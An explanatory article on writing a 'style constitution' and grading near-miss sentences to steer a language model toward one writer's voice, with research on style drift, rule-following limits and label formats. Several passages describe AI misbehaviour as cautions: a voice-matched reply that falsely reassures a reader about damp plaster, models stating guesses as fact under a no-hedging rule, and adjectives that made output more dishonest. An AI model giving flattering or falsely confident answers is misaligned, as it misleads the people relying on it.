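# Steering a language model's writing voice with a style constitution and graded example sentences

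## What is a style constitution, and how does the pipeline built on it work?

A style constitution is a document that sets out the principles and rules of one writer's voice, for a language model to follow or train on. Voice means the recurring choices of word, rhythm, structure, tone and stance that readers recognise a writer by. The method pairs the document with graded sentences, which are candidate sentences the writer has labelled good or nearly good, ideally with a reason. A nearly good sentence has one or a few faults that the writer can identify, and would pass without them.

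Joan Pellow, an invented writer, sends out a newsletter about repairing an old house. She writes short declarative sentences with concrete nouns and dry humour, and she never ends by summing up. She wants a chatbot to write drafts that sound like this typical passage of hers: "The boiler stopped on Tuesday. A man came on Friday and confirmed it." Given the same facts, a chatbot is liable to write something more like "Dealing with a broken boiler can be frustrating, but it's also a valuable reminder of the importance of regular maintenance."

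### How a model writes, and why it already has a voice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a prompt $c$ and a continuation of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the steps:

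$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Getting a different voice requires changing $c$, $\theta$, or how tokens are drawn.

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result, called a base model, has no single voice, because predicting all that text well means imitating all the people who wrote it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who can write many characters. A developer can get an assistant from a base model by writing the prompt as a dialogue and letting the model continue the assistant's part. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Developers now also post-train the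 model, adjusting its weights so that the assistant's replies fit their preferences better.

Much of the familiar chatbot style comes from post-training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from news stories, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, then ran the texts through AI detectors. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their comparison, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. Base-model prose still differed from human prose on a separate measure, how much wording a text shares with a large body of older writing. On that measure, the base models fell between the humans and the post-trained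 models in all five genres. Detectors may miss this difference because they were presumably trained largely on chatbot output.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) examined which stage of post-training flattens a model's writing. They followed two families of small open models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. At each stage the models wrote short stories, and a base model from the other family scored how surprising each token was. In the Zephyr family, surprise per token fell by 24.9% after SFT and was 24.0% below the base model after DPO. In OLMo-2 the falls were 9.2% and 7.0%. Nearly all of the measured flattening therefore came with SFT, which is also one of the main tools a style pipeline uses to restore a voice.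 The experiment used only ten story prompts and 7-billion-parameter models, and the size of the effect varied between the families. Drawing on earlier work, Nik Khah and Bahreini give one cause as "typicality bias", the tendency of people who rank answers for training to prefer familiar text.

Post-training can't fully explain why models write differently from people, though. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including base models, with human text on 24 features of style. On average, 19.9 of the 24 features differed from the human rate by more than 10%, and the instruction-tuned models did no better than the rest. All 13 models began sentences with "However" too often. They also used far fewer em dashes than people do, about 18% of the human rate, which is a reason to be cautious about copying lists of chatbot tells from the internet. Together, the two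 results probably mean that base models already drift from human prose and that post-training gives the drift its recognisable form.

The drift matters most to Pellow when she gives a model her own draft to revise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that three models revising human essays cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. Human revisers typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%. Asking a model to imitate someone doesn't remove its default style either. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six recent models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, but each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster.

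### Conditioning and fine-tuning

Conditioning steers a model while it runs, through its prompt or its decoding (selecting each output token), without changing its weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen dataset, either by changing its weights or by adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed.

Pellow's boiler example shows how prompting differs from SFT. Suppose a chat model has written "A man came on Friday and confirmed it" and gives a full stop a probability of 0.05 as the next token, because it usually continues with a comma and an explanation of the joke. (These numbers are made up.) The surprise of the full stop is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats. When Pellow puts her style constitution and ten good sentences at the top of the prompt, the probability rises to 0.25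 and the surprise falls to about 1.4 nats. This changes only the context $c$, so deleting the document restores the original probability. SFT instead adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average surprise of her example texts, which makes the full stop more likely even without the document in the prompt.

Pellow can revise a prompt in a minute, but every request has to include it. OpenAI says the advantages of fine-tuning include lower cost at scale and shorter prompts with fewer examples. But fine-tuning requires a dataset and a training run, and the model then uses its new weights for every reply, including replies on subjects the dataset didn't cover.

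OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* now opens with a notice that the company's fine-tuning platform is closed to new users. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to the notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. New users have to train with another provider or use a model whose weights are public.

### Where the word "constitution" comes from

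The term "constitution" comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote about ten principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and had the model apply them to its own output. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Given a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful in that answer, the model replies that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It is then told to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against getting into the neighbour's wifi. The researchers fine-tuned a model on many such pairs of original question and rewritten answer. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of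 answers against the principles, and the researchers used its choices as the training signal.

They called the list a constitution partly because such a short document guided so much of the training, and partly to emphasize that any developer of a general AI system ends up choosing principles for it, "even if they remain hidden or implicit".

The word "constitution" has since taken on a broader meaning. Anthropic explained in January 2026 that its earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles and that the new one gives the reasons behind them, because it believes a model that has the reasons will handle unforeseen cases better. Claude models use the text to produce training conversations and to rank possible answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in its older sense, in which a person's constitution is what the person is made of.

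A style constitution borrows its name and most of its method from constitutions about conduct. The loop of critique and rewriting is the same, but the instruction "say what is harmful in this answer" becomes "say where this paragraph explains its own joke." A conduct constitution has to specify what the model does when the honest answer will hurt someone, whereas Pellow's specifies how the answer is written, including whether a sentence may contain a semicolon. Askell and colleagues are happy for Claude's tone to vary, more playful in casual talk and more precise in technical work, as long as its character and values stay the same. Pellow fixes the tone and relies on whatever the model already has for everything else.

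Pellow also needs human labels, which Bai and colleagues did without. Many people could agree that breaking into a neighbour's wifi is wrong, but only she can say which of two jokes about a boiler is hers.

### From the document to a tested model

Pellow starts by writing the document, either from what she knows about her own writing or with help. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, describes an experiment in which a model reads Branwen's own writings and extracts an explicit manual of style. Either way, the document gives Pellow the names for faults that she needs in order to grade.

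She collects candidate sentences to grade, some from her back issues and some that a model drafted with the document in its prompt. One candidate reads: "The boiler stopped on Tuesday. A man came on Friday and confirmed it, which tells you something about plumbers." She marks it nearly good and notes that the last clause explains the joke. Cutting that clause gives her a better version of the same passage. The two versions, together with the request they both answer, form a preference pair, the kind of data DPO trains on. If she keeps rejecting sentences for a fault that no rule mentions, she adds one to the document.

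Branwen creates such contrasts from finished prose by asking a chatbot to edit a good passage, which shifts it towards the chatbot's own style. Branwen then presents the change backwards, with the chatbot's version as the draft and the original as the correction. Branwen calls these "anti-examples" and says they seem to help, but gives no measurements.

A few hundred graded sentences are enough to show a model what Pellow wants but may be too few for training. So the model receives the style constitution and the graded sentences together and writes many more sentences, on subjects such as gutters, slates and the planning office. Their quality will be uneven. Some will be in the model's default voice, only shorter, and some will repeat Pellow's own sentence about the boiler with the day changed.

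The pipeline therefore filters the candidates. A grader (a rule-based program, a model or a person) scores each one for fit with the voice. A program can count words per sentence and catch a paragraph that closes on "Overall", but it can't tell whether anything is funny. A model might, but the wording of the question matters more than one would expect. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed one of their small fine-tuned judges a series of stories, each paired with a copy whose words were randomly shuffled. The judge picked the shuffled copy in 87% of cases when asked which text was more *creative*, but reliably picked the real story when asked which was *better*. The filter leaves a smaller, cleaner set, and Pellow should have read at least a sample of it.

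She can now prompt the model, train it, or do both. To prompt it, she puts the document and the best of the good sentences at the start of each request. To train it, she uses the good texts for SFT and the preference pairs for DPO, which widens the gap in probability between the preferred text and the rejected one. Some of the training texts have to be whole passages, since a model can hardly learn from single sentences how Pellow ends a piece.

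The last step is testing on requests not used in the earlier steps. The main measure is stylistic fidelity, which is how closely the output matches her voice, as judged by readers or by a stated metric. A trained model should also be compared with a cheaper alternative, the same model with only the document in its prompt, so that she knows whether the training helped. Passages that fail go back for grading, and the cycle repeats.

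### Voice and disposition

A disposition is a model's tendency to act or choose in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from its training examples. Voice and disposition can vary separately. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, who train for character as well as manner, asked several versions of one model where to buy steroids. The original said flatly that it couldn't help. A casual version said it wasn't comfortable with that kind of thing, and a poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. Maiya and colleagues count all of the answers as refusals, so the versions share a disposition despite their different voices.

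A reply can also match the voice but be dishonest, which is harder to spot. Suppose a reader tells Pellow's model that he has plastered his first wall, which is damp, with ordinary gypsum plaster, and asks whether it will last. One reply is "That's a tidy job for a first wall. It will hold." Another is "That's a tidy job for a first wall. It will be on the floor by March." Both are short, warm and sound like Pellow, but only the second is honest, because gypsum plaster fails on damp walls. A grader that scores only her voice would pass both, so a builder who wants honest replies has to test for honesty separately.

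Some rules about voice also affect how certain the writing sounds. "Write short declarative sentences and don't hedge" describes Pellow's voice fairly well, but she hedges little because she has usually been up the ladder and looked. A model that follows the same rule will tell a reader that the damp comes from the gutter even when it is only guessing.

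## What should a document describing a voice contain?

"Don't hedge" accurately describes Pellow's sentences but is a poor instruction for a model, which lacks Pellow's first-hand knowledge. Style constitutions contain many lines like this, which describe finished prose to someone who already knows the writer. A model needs instructions it can use to write the next sentence.

The statements in such a document fall into roughly five kinds: adjectives, checkable rules, banned phrases, principles with reasons, and rules for settling conflicts.

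### What a model can do with each kind of statement

An adjective such as "dry" changes a model's output, but sometimes in unintended ways. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, searched two small models for adjectives whose effect differed from what people expect. They generated text with and without each adjective and had a judge compare the two. Asking Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text made the result more dishonest 97% of the time, and asking it to make text "humorous" made the text more demeaning every time. Some adjectives instead failed to produce a quality people expect, such as detail in a "thorough" text. The models date from 2024 and the search targeted bad cases, so the rates are weak evidence about a typical adjective in a current model. Still, asking only for "dry" text doesn't rule out sneering at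 the reader.

A checkable rule is one that a short program can score, such as a limit on sentence length. Models tend to follow such rules approximately. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 48 words when the target is 50, showing that it understood the rule but still failed it. Pellow should therefore write ranges instead of exact figures, and expect some drafts to satisfy every such rule and still be dull.

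Bans on phrases are the easiest rules for a model to follow. When Vasileva gave models eight or more rules at once, they avoided a forbidden word 89% as often as when they had only that rule. But a ban doesn't remove the habit behind the phrase. A model that can't write "a valuable reminder of the importance of regular maintenance" can still write "a useful lesson in why maintenance matters", which is no better for Pellow.

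Principles with reasons are meant to guide the model in cases that no list of rules covers. From "Never explain a joke, because these readers have all owned a boiler", the model can also infer something about how much plumbing to explain. No program can check whether a draft follows such a principle, and the evidence that reasons help with style is anecdotal. *Writing With Robots* (2026), by a blogger who publishes as Against Moloch, annotates a style guide that Claude uses to give feedback on drafts, not to write them. The blogger finds that Claude does much better when a principle comes with an example of the form "this, not that". One entry recommends "it is not clear whether MechaBrain is reliable" over both "I think MechaBrain might be unreliable" and "MechaBrain is unreliable".

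The fifth kind is a rule for deciding which of two conflicting rules the model should follow. Few people think to write one until a draft has gone wrong.

Here is what Pellow might do with three vague statements from her first attempt:

| First attempt | Testable version | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Short sentences" | At least half the sentences have 12 words or fewer, and none has more than 25. | A program |
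| "Dry" | Report the mishap as a plain fact. Nothing after it comments on it, and the reader is never the butt of it. | A person, or a model that answers one question: does the joke survive if the last clause goes? |
| "Confident, doesn't hedge" | State as fact only what Pellow's notes record. Mark anything else as a guess, once, with "probably" or "I think". | A person or model with the notes alongside |

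The first rule separates Pellow's boiler passage, whose sentences have five and eight words, from the chatbot's version, which is one sentence of 20. The second rule catches "which tells you something about plumbers". Making the third rule testable changed its meaning, because it now allows hedges that the original forbade. The new version is closer to what Pellow wanted, since she never wanted a model that was confident about everything. Rewriting rules to be testable often leads to corrections like this, which is the best reason to do it.

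### Gwern Branwen's *Manual of Style*

Branwen, the essayist who experimented with an extracted style manual, also keeps a *Manual of Style* for the website Gwern.net. The manual is mainly for outsiders such as language models. It is very long and covers prose, page layout, links, poetry, code and file names.

Branwen's condensed version is seven paragraphs long. Its first sentence is a request for a terse "classic style" that is "analytic, declarative, and unhedged", and a later paragraph includes an instruction for editors to remove stock chatbot words such as "delve". Those two passages contain nearly all its guidance on voice. The rest covers matters like spelling, date formats, image captions and the flags to use in Bash scripts.

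The full manual has better material. One rule makes the writing more formal as the topic gets stranger and allows jokes on safe topics. However, Branwen writes that formality should be "inverse" to novelty and then describes the opposite relationship. A human reader will see what Branwen means, but a model is given two conflicting instructions. Branwen also addresses the problem Pellow had with confidence. He tells writers to avoid hedging but to express probability with a fixed set of eight terms, running from "certain" through "likely" and "possible" to "impossible". A model can therefore drop "it could be argued that" without overstating its certainty, and a program can look for terms outside the set.

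A separate guide contains instructions for a language model writing an essay for the site. It describes the audience as technically literate people who skim before reading closely, specifies a sceptical tone, and bans phrases such as "tapestry of" and "it is important to note". Its workflow begins with restating the task in one sentence and ends with notes for the editor, in which the model lists its critical assumptions and the sections it is least confident in. Some steps include numerical targets, such as an average sentence length of 15 to 25 words.

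The guide also has a table of seven pitfalls with fixes, which vary in quality. For excessive hedging, Branwen says to delete the hedge, state the claim and then give the evidence, which a model can do. For "sounding like generic AI output", the fix is to rewrite sentences that are bland or overly general. This is nearly circular because a model that could reliably spot its own bland sentences would hardly need the table. A second table works better because it starts from symptoms. For example, if an essay feels "blandly informative", the model should add explicit evaluations and say which claims matter more than others.

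Of the 15 items in the final checklist, only the check for banned phrases is plainly about voice. A second item, which requires the approved probability words, is partly about voice. Most of the others cover formatting, such as link titles, footnote lengths and where the editor's notes go.

This is reasonable for a website with its own markup, but anyone who copies the manual as a template for a voice will get mostly typesetting rules. Formatting rules and voice rules also belong in different places. Branwen already runs automatic checks and rewrites over the site, and a script can fix dates consistently. Pellow can do the same with her spelling and headings, and keep the constitution for choices that need judgement. A few items involve both formatting and voice, such as dashes, where the spacing is formatting but how often a writer uses them is part of the voice.

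### Writing it from memory, extracting it, or learning it from data

Branwen's manual bans hedging, but one of its example rewrites includes "I speculate that maybe". Slips like this are probably normal. Writers remember the advice they try to follow, but they don't notice much of what makes their prose recognisable, such as how often they start a sentence with "And".

People misjudge their own style even with the text in front of them. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts for tasks where personal style mattered to them. The edits moved the drafts towards the participants' unaided writing, but on an automatic measure of style the results were still closer to the model's writing than to their own. Even so, participants often felt that the edited text represented them. The study didn't ask anyone to describe a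 voice from memory, which seems harder.

Some writers also describe a voice they don't have yet. Against Moloch openly states that its guide describes what the writing should become. Such a guide suits an editor whose job is to push the writer toward that voice, but a model asked to reproduce Pellow's existing voice from one would reproduce the voice she wants to have instead.

The second method is to have a model describe the voice. For the blog Against Moloch, Claude conducted a long interview, read past work and wrote the first guide. That guide worked well, and the blogger has since been rewriting it from scratch based on experience. An interview can bring out intentions that don't show in the samples, while reading the samples can reveal habits that an interview would miss, especially if someone counts how often they occur. *Anti-AI Writing*, a reference file for a writer called Alex,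 records about 48 pairs of scare quotes per 2,000-word essay. It calls them the most distinctive device in Alex's work, and drafts without them had read as generic.

A model that sees only good samples has a further difficulty, which is that it can't easily tell what is distinctive about them. "Uses clear language" is true of Pellow and of most people who can write. Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, got round this by comparing the writer's text with what the model would have written anyway. They took a set of writing tasks $X$ and the texts $G$ that people had really written for them. A large model $M_L$ first attempted each task without help, and then wrote rules $P$ to account for the gap:

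$$Y_z = M_L(X), \qquad P = M_L(Y_z, G)$$

In the example of Pellow's boiler, $Y_z$ is the sentence about a valuable reminder, $G$ is her two short sentences, and a rule in $P$ might be "give the events in order and draw no lesson." Shashidhar and colleagues then trained a small model, which they call a preference agent, to write such rules from the task alone. For each new task, the agent writes a set of rules, typically 100 to 150 tokens long, and the large model follows them. A style constitution, in contrast, is one fixed document used for every task.

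The tests used company emails, *New Yorker* articles and product reviews. In 84.5% of comparisons, human judges thought the method's output was closer to the real text than the large model's unaided attempt. In 73.4%, they thought it was closer than the output of a large model given a few examples. The benefit of the comparison step is less certain. Against an agent whose rules came from the real texts alone, GPT-4o chose the full method 63.4% of the time, but human judges chose it only 52.0% of the time, which is close to chance. The method did pick up individual styles, since agents trained on five different email senders each did best at imitating their own sender.

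Shashidhar and colleagues also had expert annotators write rules by hand, as clearly and specifically as they could. These rules performed 16.8% worse than the model's. Llama models also performed worse with rules written by GPT-4 than with rules written by Llama. The researchers suggest that words like "concise" and "informal" mean slightly different things to different people and models. The annotators weren't describing their own writing and the models are now old, so this is weak evidence against writing a document by hand, but it is a decent reason to let the model that will follow the document propose its wording.

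Later work has mostly dropped the small trained agent and kept the idea of inferring written preferences. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a progression from PRELUDE and CIPHER (2024), which infer preferences from a user's edits, to PROSE (2025), which infers richer ones from samples of the user's writing. The prompts in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) show how simple the procedure has become. They give the model its own summary of an article and the user's revision, and ask it to list the preferences that explain what the user changed or left alone, considering features such as diction, sentence length and punctuation. Later requests include the running list and instruct the model to "closely follow and strongly emphasize" it.

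Edits are good evidence because they show what Pellow does when a sentence annoys her, which may differ from what she says she does. They are also noisy, because if she cuts a sentence about slates to save space, a model may conclude that she dislikes slates. She would probably do best to let a model draft rules from her edits and from comparisons like the one above, check the ones that can be checked by counting against her back issues, and delete any she can't find there.

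### Borrowed lists of "AI tells"

A ready-made list of chatbot habits can also ban habits of the writer, and a model that follows it would then lose part of the writer's voice. Alex's file is such a list, adapted from Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing. A check against Alex's published work found that seven of its sections ban something Alex does. For example, the list allows at most one em dash (or one pair) per paragraph and recommends trying commas or parentheses first, but Alex's essays have 29 em dashes in 2,059 words and no parentheses.

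The lists can also be wrong about chatbots. *Anti-AI Writing* says models use em dashes three to five times as often as humans do, but *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* found the opposite. Pellow should check her own model's output before she writes a rule about em dashes.

The file handles conflicts by marking exceptions, and some of these are better rules than the bans they amend. For example, the list forbids the pattern "it's not X, it's Y", but an exception allows it when someone has actually claimed X, rather than the writer inventing X just to reject it. Other exceptions depend on the type of writing, so em dashes are normal in Alex's essays but forbidden in short notes.

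### How many rules a model can follow at once

A thorough document soon has more rules than a model can keep together. If a model keeps each rule with probability $p$, and failures are independent, it keeps all $k$ of them with probability

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ rules}) = p^k$$

If a draft keeps each rule with probability $p = 0.95$, independently of the others, it keeps all of 20 rules about 36% of the time and all of 40 rules about 13%. Vasileva found that failures are nearly independent, except among rules that depend on the same thing, such as two rules that both count sentences. Choosing rules that supposedly go well together therefore helps little.

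In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules set features such as the word count, the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence, and the rest required or forbade particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Formatting the rules as bullets, plain text, prose or a table made no consistent difference across models. Putting them in the system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) helped some models and hurt others.

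Vasileva's rules were much harder, including hidden messages and sentences that state their own length, and the 15 models she tested failed with fewer of them. The best, GPT-5.5, had less than a 50% chance of following every rule once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 fell below 50% at three or fewer. Asking models to plan first didn't help. Having them check and revise their own drafts, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle one or two more rules at most. Newer models will probably handle more.

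These scores overstate the problem for a writer, because a draft that breaks one style rule in 40 needs only one edit. Sonnet 5's 24% at 40 rules corresponds to keeping each rule about 96% of the time. Pellow should be more concerned about which rules get broken. In Vasileva's tests, compliance with rules about structure, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, fell twice as fast with each added rule as compliance with rules about words. A document with many rules may therefore produce drafts that avoid all her banned phrases but are still structured like a chatbot's essay.

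Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier test in which models had to follow constraints on things like style and format over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In another test, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. In a third, which used ten instructions, a model acting as judge put the success rate at 65.7% while a program found 21.3%, so a program should check every rule it can.

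This evidence favours a short document. Pellow might keep about a dozen rules in it, choosing those her model breaks when it isn't given them, and move the rest into a script or a second pass over the draft. None of these studies tested a dozen rules of voice specifically, so the number is a guess.

### Conflicts and over-literal rules

Rules can also conflict. Pellow wants trade terms explained at first use and nothing explained after a joke. Eventually a joke will end on the first use of a trade term, such as "flaunching" (the mortar around the base of a chimney pot), and the two rules will contradict each other.

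A model given conflicting instructions will usually settle the conflict without mentioning it. For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in writing instructions, including contradictions of style. When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When told only to write, it mentioned the conflict in just 45% of cases, and GPT-4o almost never did. The test used clear contradictions. Annotators revised pairs they considered ambiguous, such as one rule asking for 150 to 200 words and another asking for a "brief" email. Style documents contain many such pairs, and models presumably flag them even less often.

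When instructions conflict, the model's choice also depends on its own priorities. Vasileva told models to avoid the letter "e" and also to include the word "telephone". They included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. All 15 models showed the same priorities across her impossible tasks, including favouring natural prose over an imposed structure. Pellow may want different priorities, so she has to write them down: accuracy first, then clarity, then rhythm, then the joke. For flaunching, she can add that the explanation goes in the sentence before the joke.

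Alex's file also has a rule of precedence, under which a separate profile of Alex's voice outranks the whole list and any section without a marked exception applies in full. But one section without a marked exception bans "furthermore", while an exception in a later section keeps the word as a real feature of Alex's English. The precedence rule resolves this conflict only if the profile mentions the word.

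A model can also take a sound rule too far when the rule doesn't state its limits. Against Moloch tends to hedge and told Claude to resist that tendency, and Claude now sometimes pushes for claims that are too definite. A request for insight beyond the bare facts led Claude to seek a profound point in every newsletter item, including items that were only news.

Frequencies carry the same risk, because a model could treat "48 pairs of scare quotes per essay" as a quota and insert them arbitrarily. Alex's file guards against this by also specifying that the quotes go around jargon or received wisdom that Alex is about to attack. Pellow's rule about jokes also needs to specify the occasion. Most weeks something in the house breaks and gives Pellow a reason to joke, but when nothing breaks, the newsletter has no joke.

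## Why label sentences nearly good, and how is it done?

A style constitution can limit Pellow's jokes to the weeks when something has broken, but it can't easily specify which of two jokes about the same leak is hers. Examples can show this, and nearly good sentences are more useful than plainly bad ones because they differ from a good sentence in only one or two respects, so the label narrows down the fault. A plainly bad sentence differs in almost everything, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

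### Near misses

Patrick Winston introduced this idea in his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, about a program that learned concepts such as "arch". In a lecture available from MIT OpenCourseWare, the arch is made of blocks, some of which support another. The counterexample lacks that support but is otherwise almost the same, so a learner can conclude that an arch needs the support. Winston called such a counterexample a near miss. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) defines the term as a negative example very similar to a positive one.

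A near miss teaches something only if the difference is small. Suppose a rejected example differs from a good one in $k$ respects, and any one of them, or any combination, might be the reason for rejecting it. The number of possible explanations is

$$N = 2^k - 1$$

One difference allows one explanation, three allow seven, and eight allow 255. A language model doesn't work through a list of explanations, so the formula only measures how ambiguous the evidence is.

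The learner must also be able to identify the difference. If a description of the blocks left out which ones support which, the arch and the near miss could look identical. Pellow has the same problem when a sentence sounds wrong to her and she can't say why.

### One idea in six versions

Pellow's roofer promised to finish in two days and is still there three weeks later. She might label six ways of reporting this as follows.

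| Version | Label | Fault | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The roofer said two days. He has his own mug now." | Good | None | None |
| "The roofer said two days. He has his own mug now, so you can guess how that went." | Nearly good | The last clause explains the joke | Nothing after a mishap comments on it |
| "The roofer said two days. He is part of the household now." | Nearly good | A general phrase replaces the mug | Use concrete nouns |
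| "The roofer said two days. The rafters were rotten. He has his own mug now." | Nearly good | Her notes record only that the roofer suspected rot | State as fact only what the notes record |
| "The roofer said two days, and he has his own mug now." | Nearly good | There is no pause before the joke | No rule yet |
| "Home repairs often take longer than expected, but the relationships we build along the way make it all worthwhile." | Neither | Almost everything | Several |

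A sentence is nearly good if Pellow can fix it with one small change and say what the change was. She leaves the sentence about relationships out of the graded set because she would have to rewrite it from scratch.

The version joined by "and" has 12 words and breaks no rule in her document. She still dislikes it, so a rule must be missing, perhaps "put a full stop before the turn". The version with the rafters sounds exactly like her, and someone would have to compare it with her notes to find its fault. A model given only the label might infer that she dislikes bad news.

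Even a fault that is visible in the wording can be ambiguous. Take the version ending "so you can guess how that went", labelled nearly good with no reason. Next to the good version, it fits at least three rules:

- Don't explain the joke.
- Don't address the reader as "you".
- Don't let a sentence run past 12 words.

These rules give different results for new sentences. "You will need a bucket" is acceptable to Pellow but breaks the rule against "you". "The plumber put the new tap on backwards and charged for the old one as well" has 16 words, which her document allows but the 12-word rule does not. So a single edit can still change several things.

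She could settle the matter by labeling another sentence nearly good. "He has his own mug now, which says it all" doesn't address the reader and has only 10 words, so only the rule about explaining jokes would account for both labels. But it's quicker to write "explains the joke" beside the original label.

### Labels, scores, choices and edits

Two labels are the fastest format, and they give Pellow a set of good sentences to put in a prompt. But a good sentence about slates and a nearly good one about plaster differ in far more than quality, so a nearly good sentence works as a near miss only when it is paired with a good version of the same sentence.

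A scale from 1 to 10 also records how far a sentence falls short, but people use scales differently. In the study of professional writers described below, one writer's median score for unedited model paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each writer's mean, dividing by that writer's standard deviation, and converting back to a scale of 1 to 10. Even a single rater like Pellow may use the scale differently from one day to the next. Correcting each session's scores in the same way would help only if the batches of sentences were about equally good.

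Choosing between two texts avoids the problem of scales. Developers commonly collect preferences by showing someone two model outputs and asking which is better. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) object that the two outputs may differ in many ways and be equally bad, and that the person usually can't answer "neither". They propose having a writer edit one output instead. The edited text then counts as preferred to the original, and the changes show where the faults were.

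To test this, they had GPT-4o turn published paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, into writing instructions. Three chat models from 2024 then wrote a paragraph for each of 1,057 instructions. In a pilot, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described the faults in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 descriptions into seven categories: cliché, purple prose, unnecessary exposition, awkward wording, poor sentence structure, lack of detail, and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers then edited the full set. For each fault, they selected the words, rewrote or deleted them, and chose a category. Only 10 of their 8,035 edits fell outside the seven categories.

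Twelve of these writers later ranked three versions of paragraphs that they hadn't edited themselves. The researchers had planned to include four versions, but people struggled to tell their second choice from their third. The writers ranked the version edited by another writer first 65% of the time. Its average rank was about 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the version edited by a model and 2.5 for the unedited one. In the other 35% of rankings, an expert preferred one of the model's versions to a fellow expert's edit. Such disagreement is a problem for a dataset about good writing in general, but it matters less to Pellow because she only needs to record her own preferences.

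The work takes a reasonable amount of time. A batch of 25 paragraphs typically took three hours, or about seven minutes per paragraph and just under a minute per edit.

An edited paragraph, however, differs from its original in too many ways to be a near miss. Each has about eight edits, and any of 255 combinations of them could explain why the edited version is better. Keeping the edits separate solves this, because each one then gives its own pair. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) did something close to this after training models on 1,000 edited paragraphs to judge writing. It applied the edits to test paragraphs one at a time, and each edit raised the median score by about 0.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. The judge had therefore learned something about the individual faults, even though it had seen only paragraphs with all of their edits or none.

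The same work compared three label formats by turning the edited paragraphs into choices between two versions, scores, or both, and training judges on each format. One judge was ModernBERT, a small model that classifies text but doesn't generate it, and the other was Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger chat model. The judges were tested on picking the better of two texts, where guessing gets 50%.

| What the judge learned from | ModernBERT | Llama 3.1 70B |
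|---|---|---|
| Choices | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| Scores | 73.4% | 47.9% |
| Choices and scores | 74.3% | 60.6% |
| Choices with written reasons | Not tested | 70.2% |

Scores worked better than choices for one model and worse for the other. Among the formats without reasons, combining scores and choices gave the best result for both models, but it also doubled the number of training items.

The gain from reasons is more impressive, especially because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, following a handful of examples from two professional writers, and the judge saw no reasons during the test. Pellow's own reasons should be better. However, the test measured judgement of general quality, which is quite different from writing in one person's voice.

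One part of the test is closer to her case because it pairs excerpts by award-winning authors with students' imitations of them. On that part, ModernBERT scored 67.0% after learning from choices and 59.3% after learning from scores, which slightly favours choices for fine distinctions. Llama did no better than guessing with any of the three formats that lacked reasons. Neither study tested whether near misses teach a voice better than plainly bad sentences do, so the support for near misses still comes mostly from Winston's argument.

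A sensible procedure for Pellow is to apply the two labels, then edit each nearly good sentence until it is good and briefly note why she changed it. This gives her a label, a preference pair, the location of the fault and a reason for the edit.

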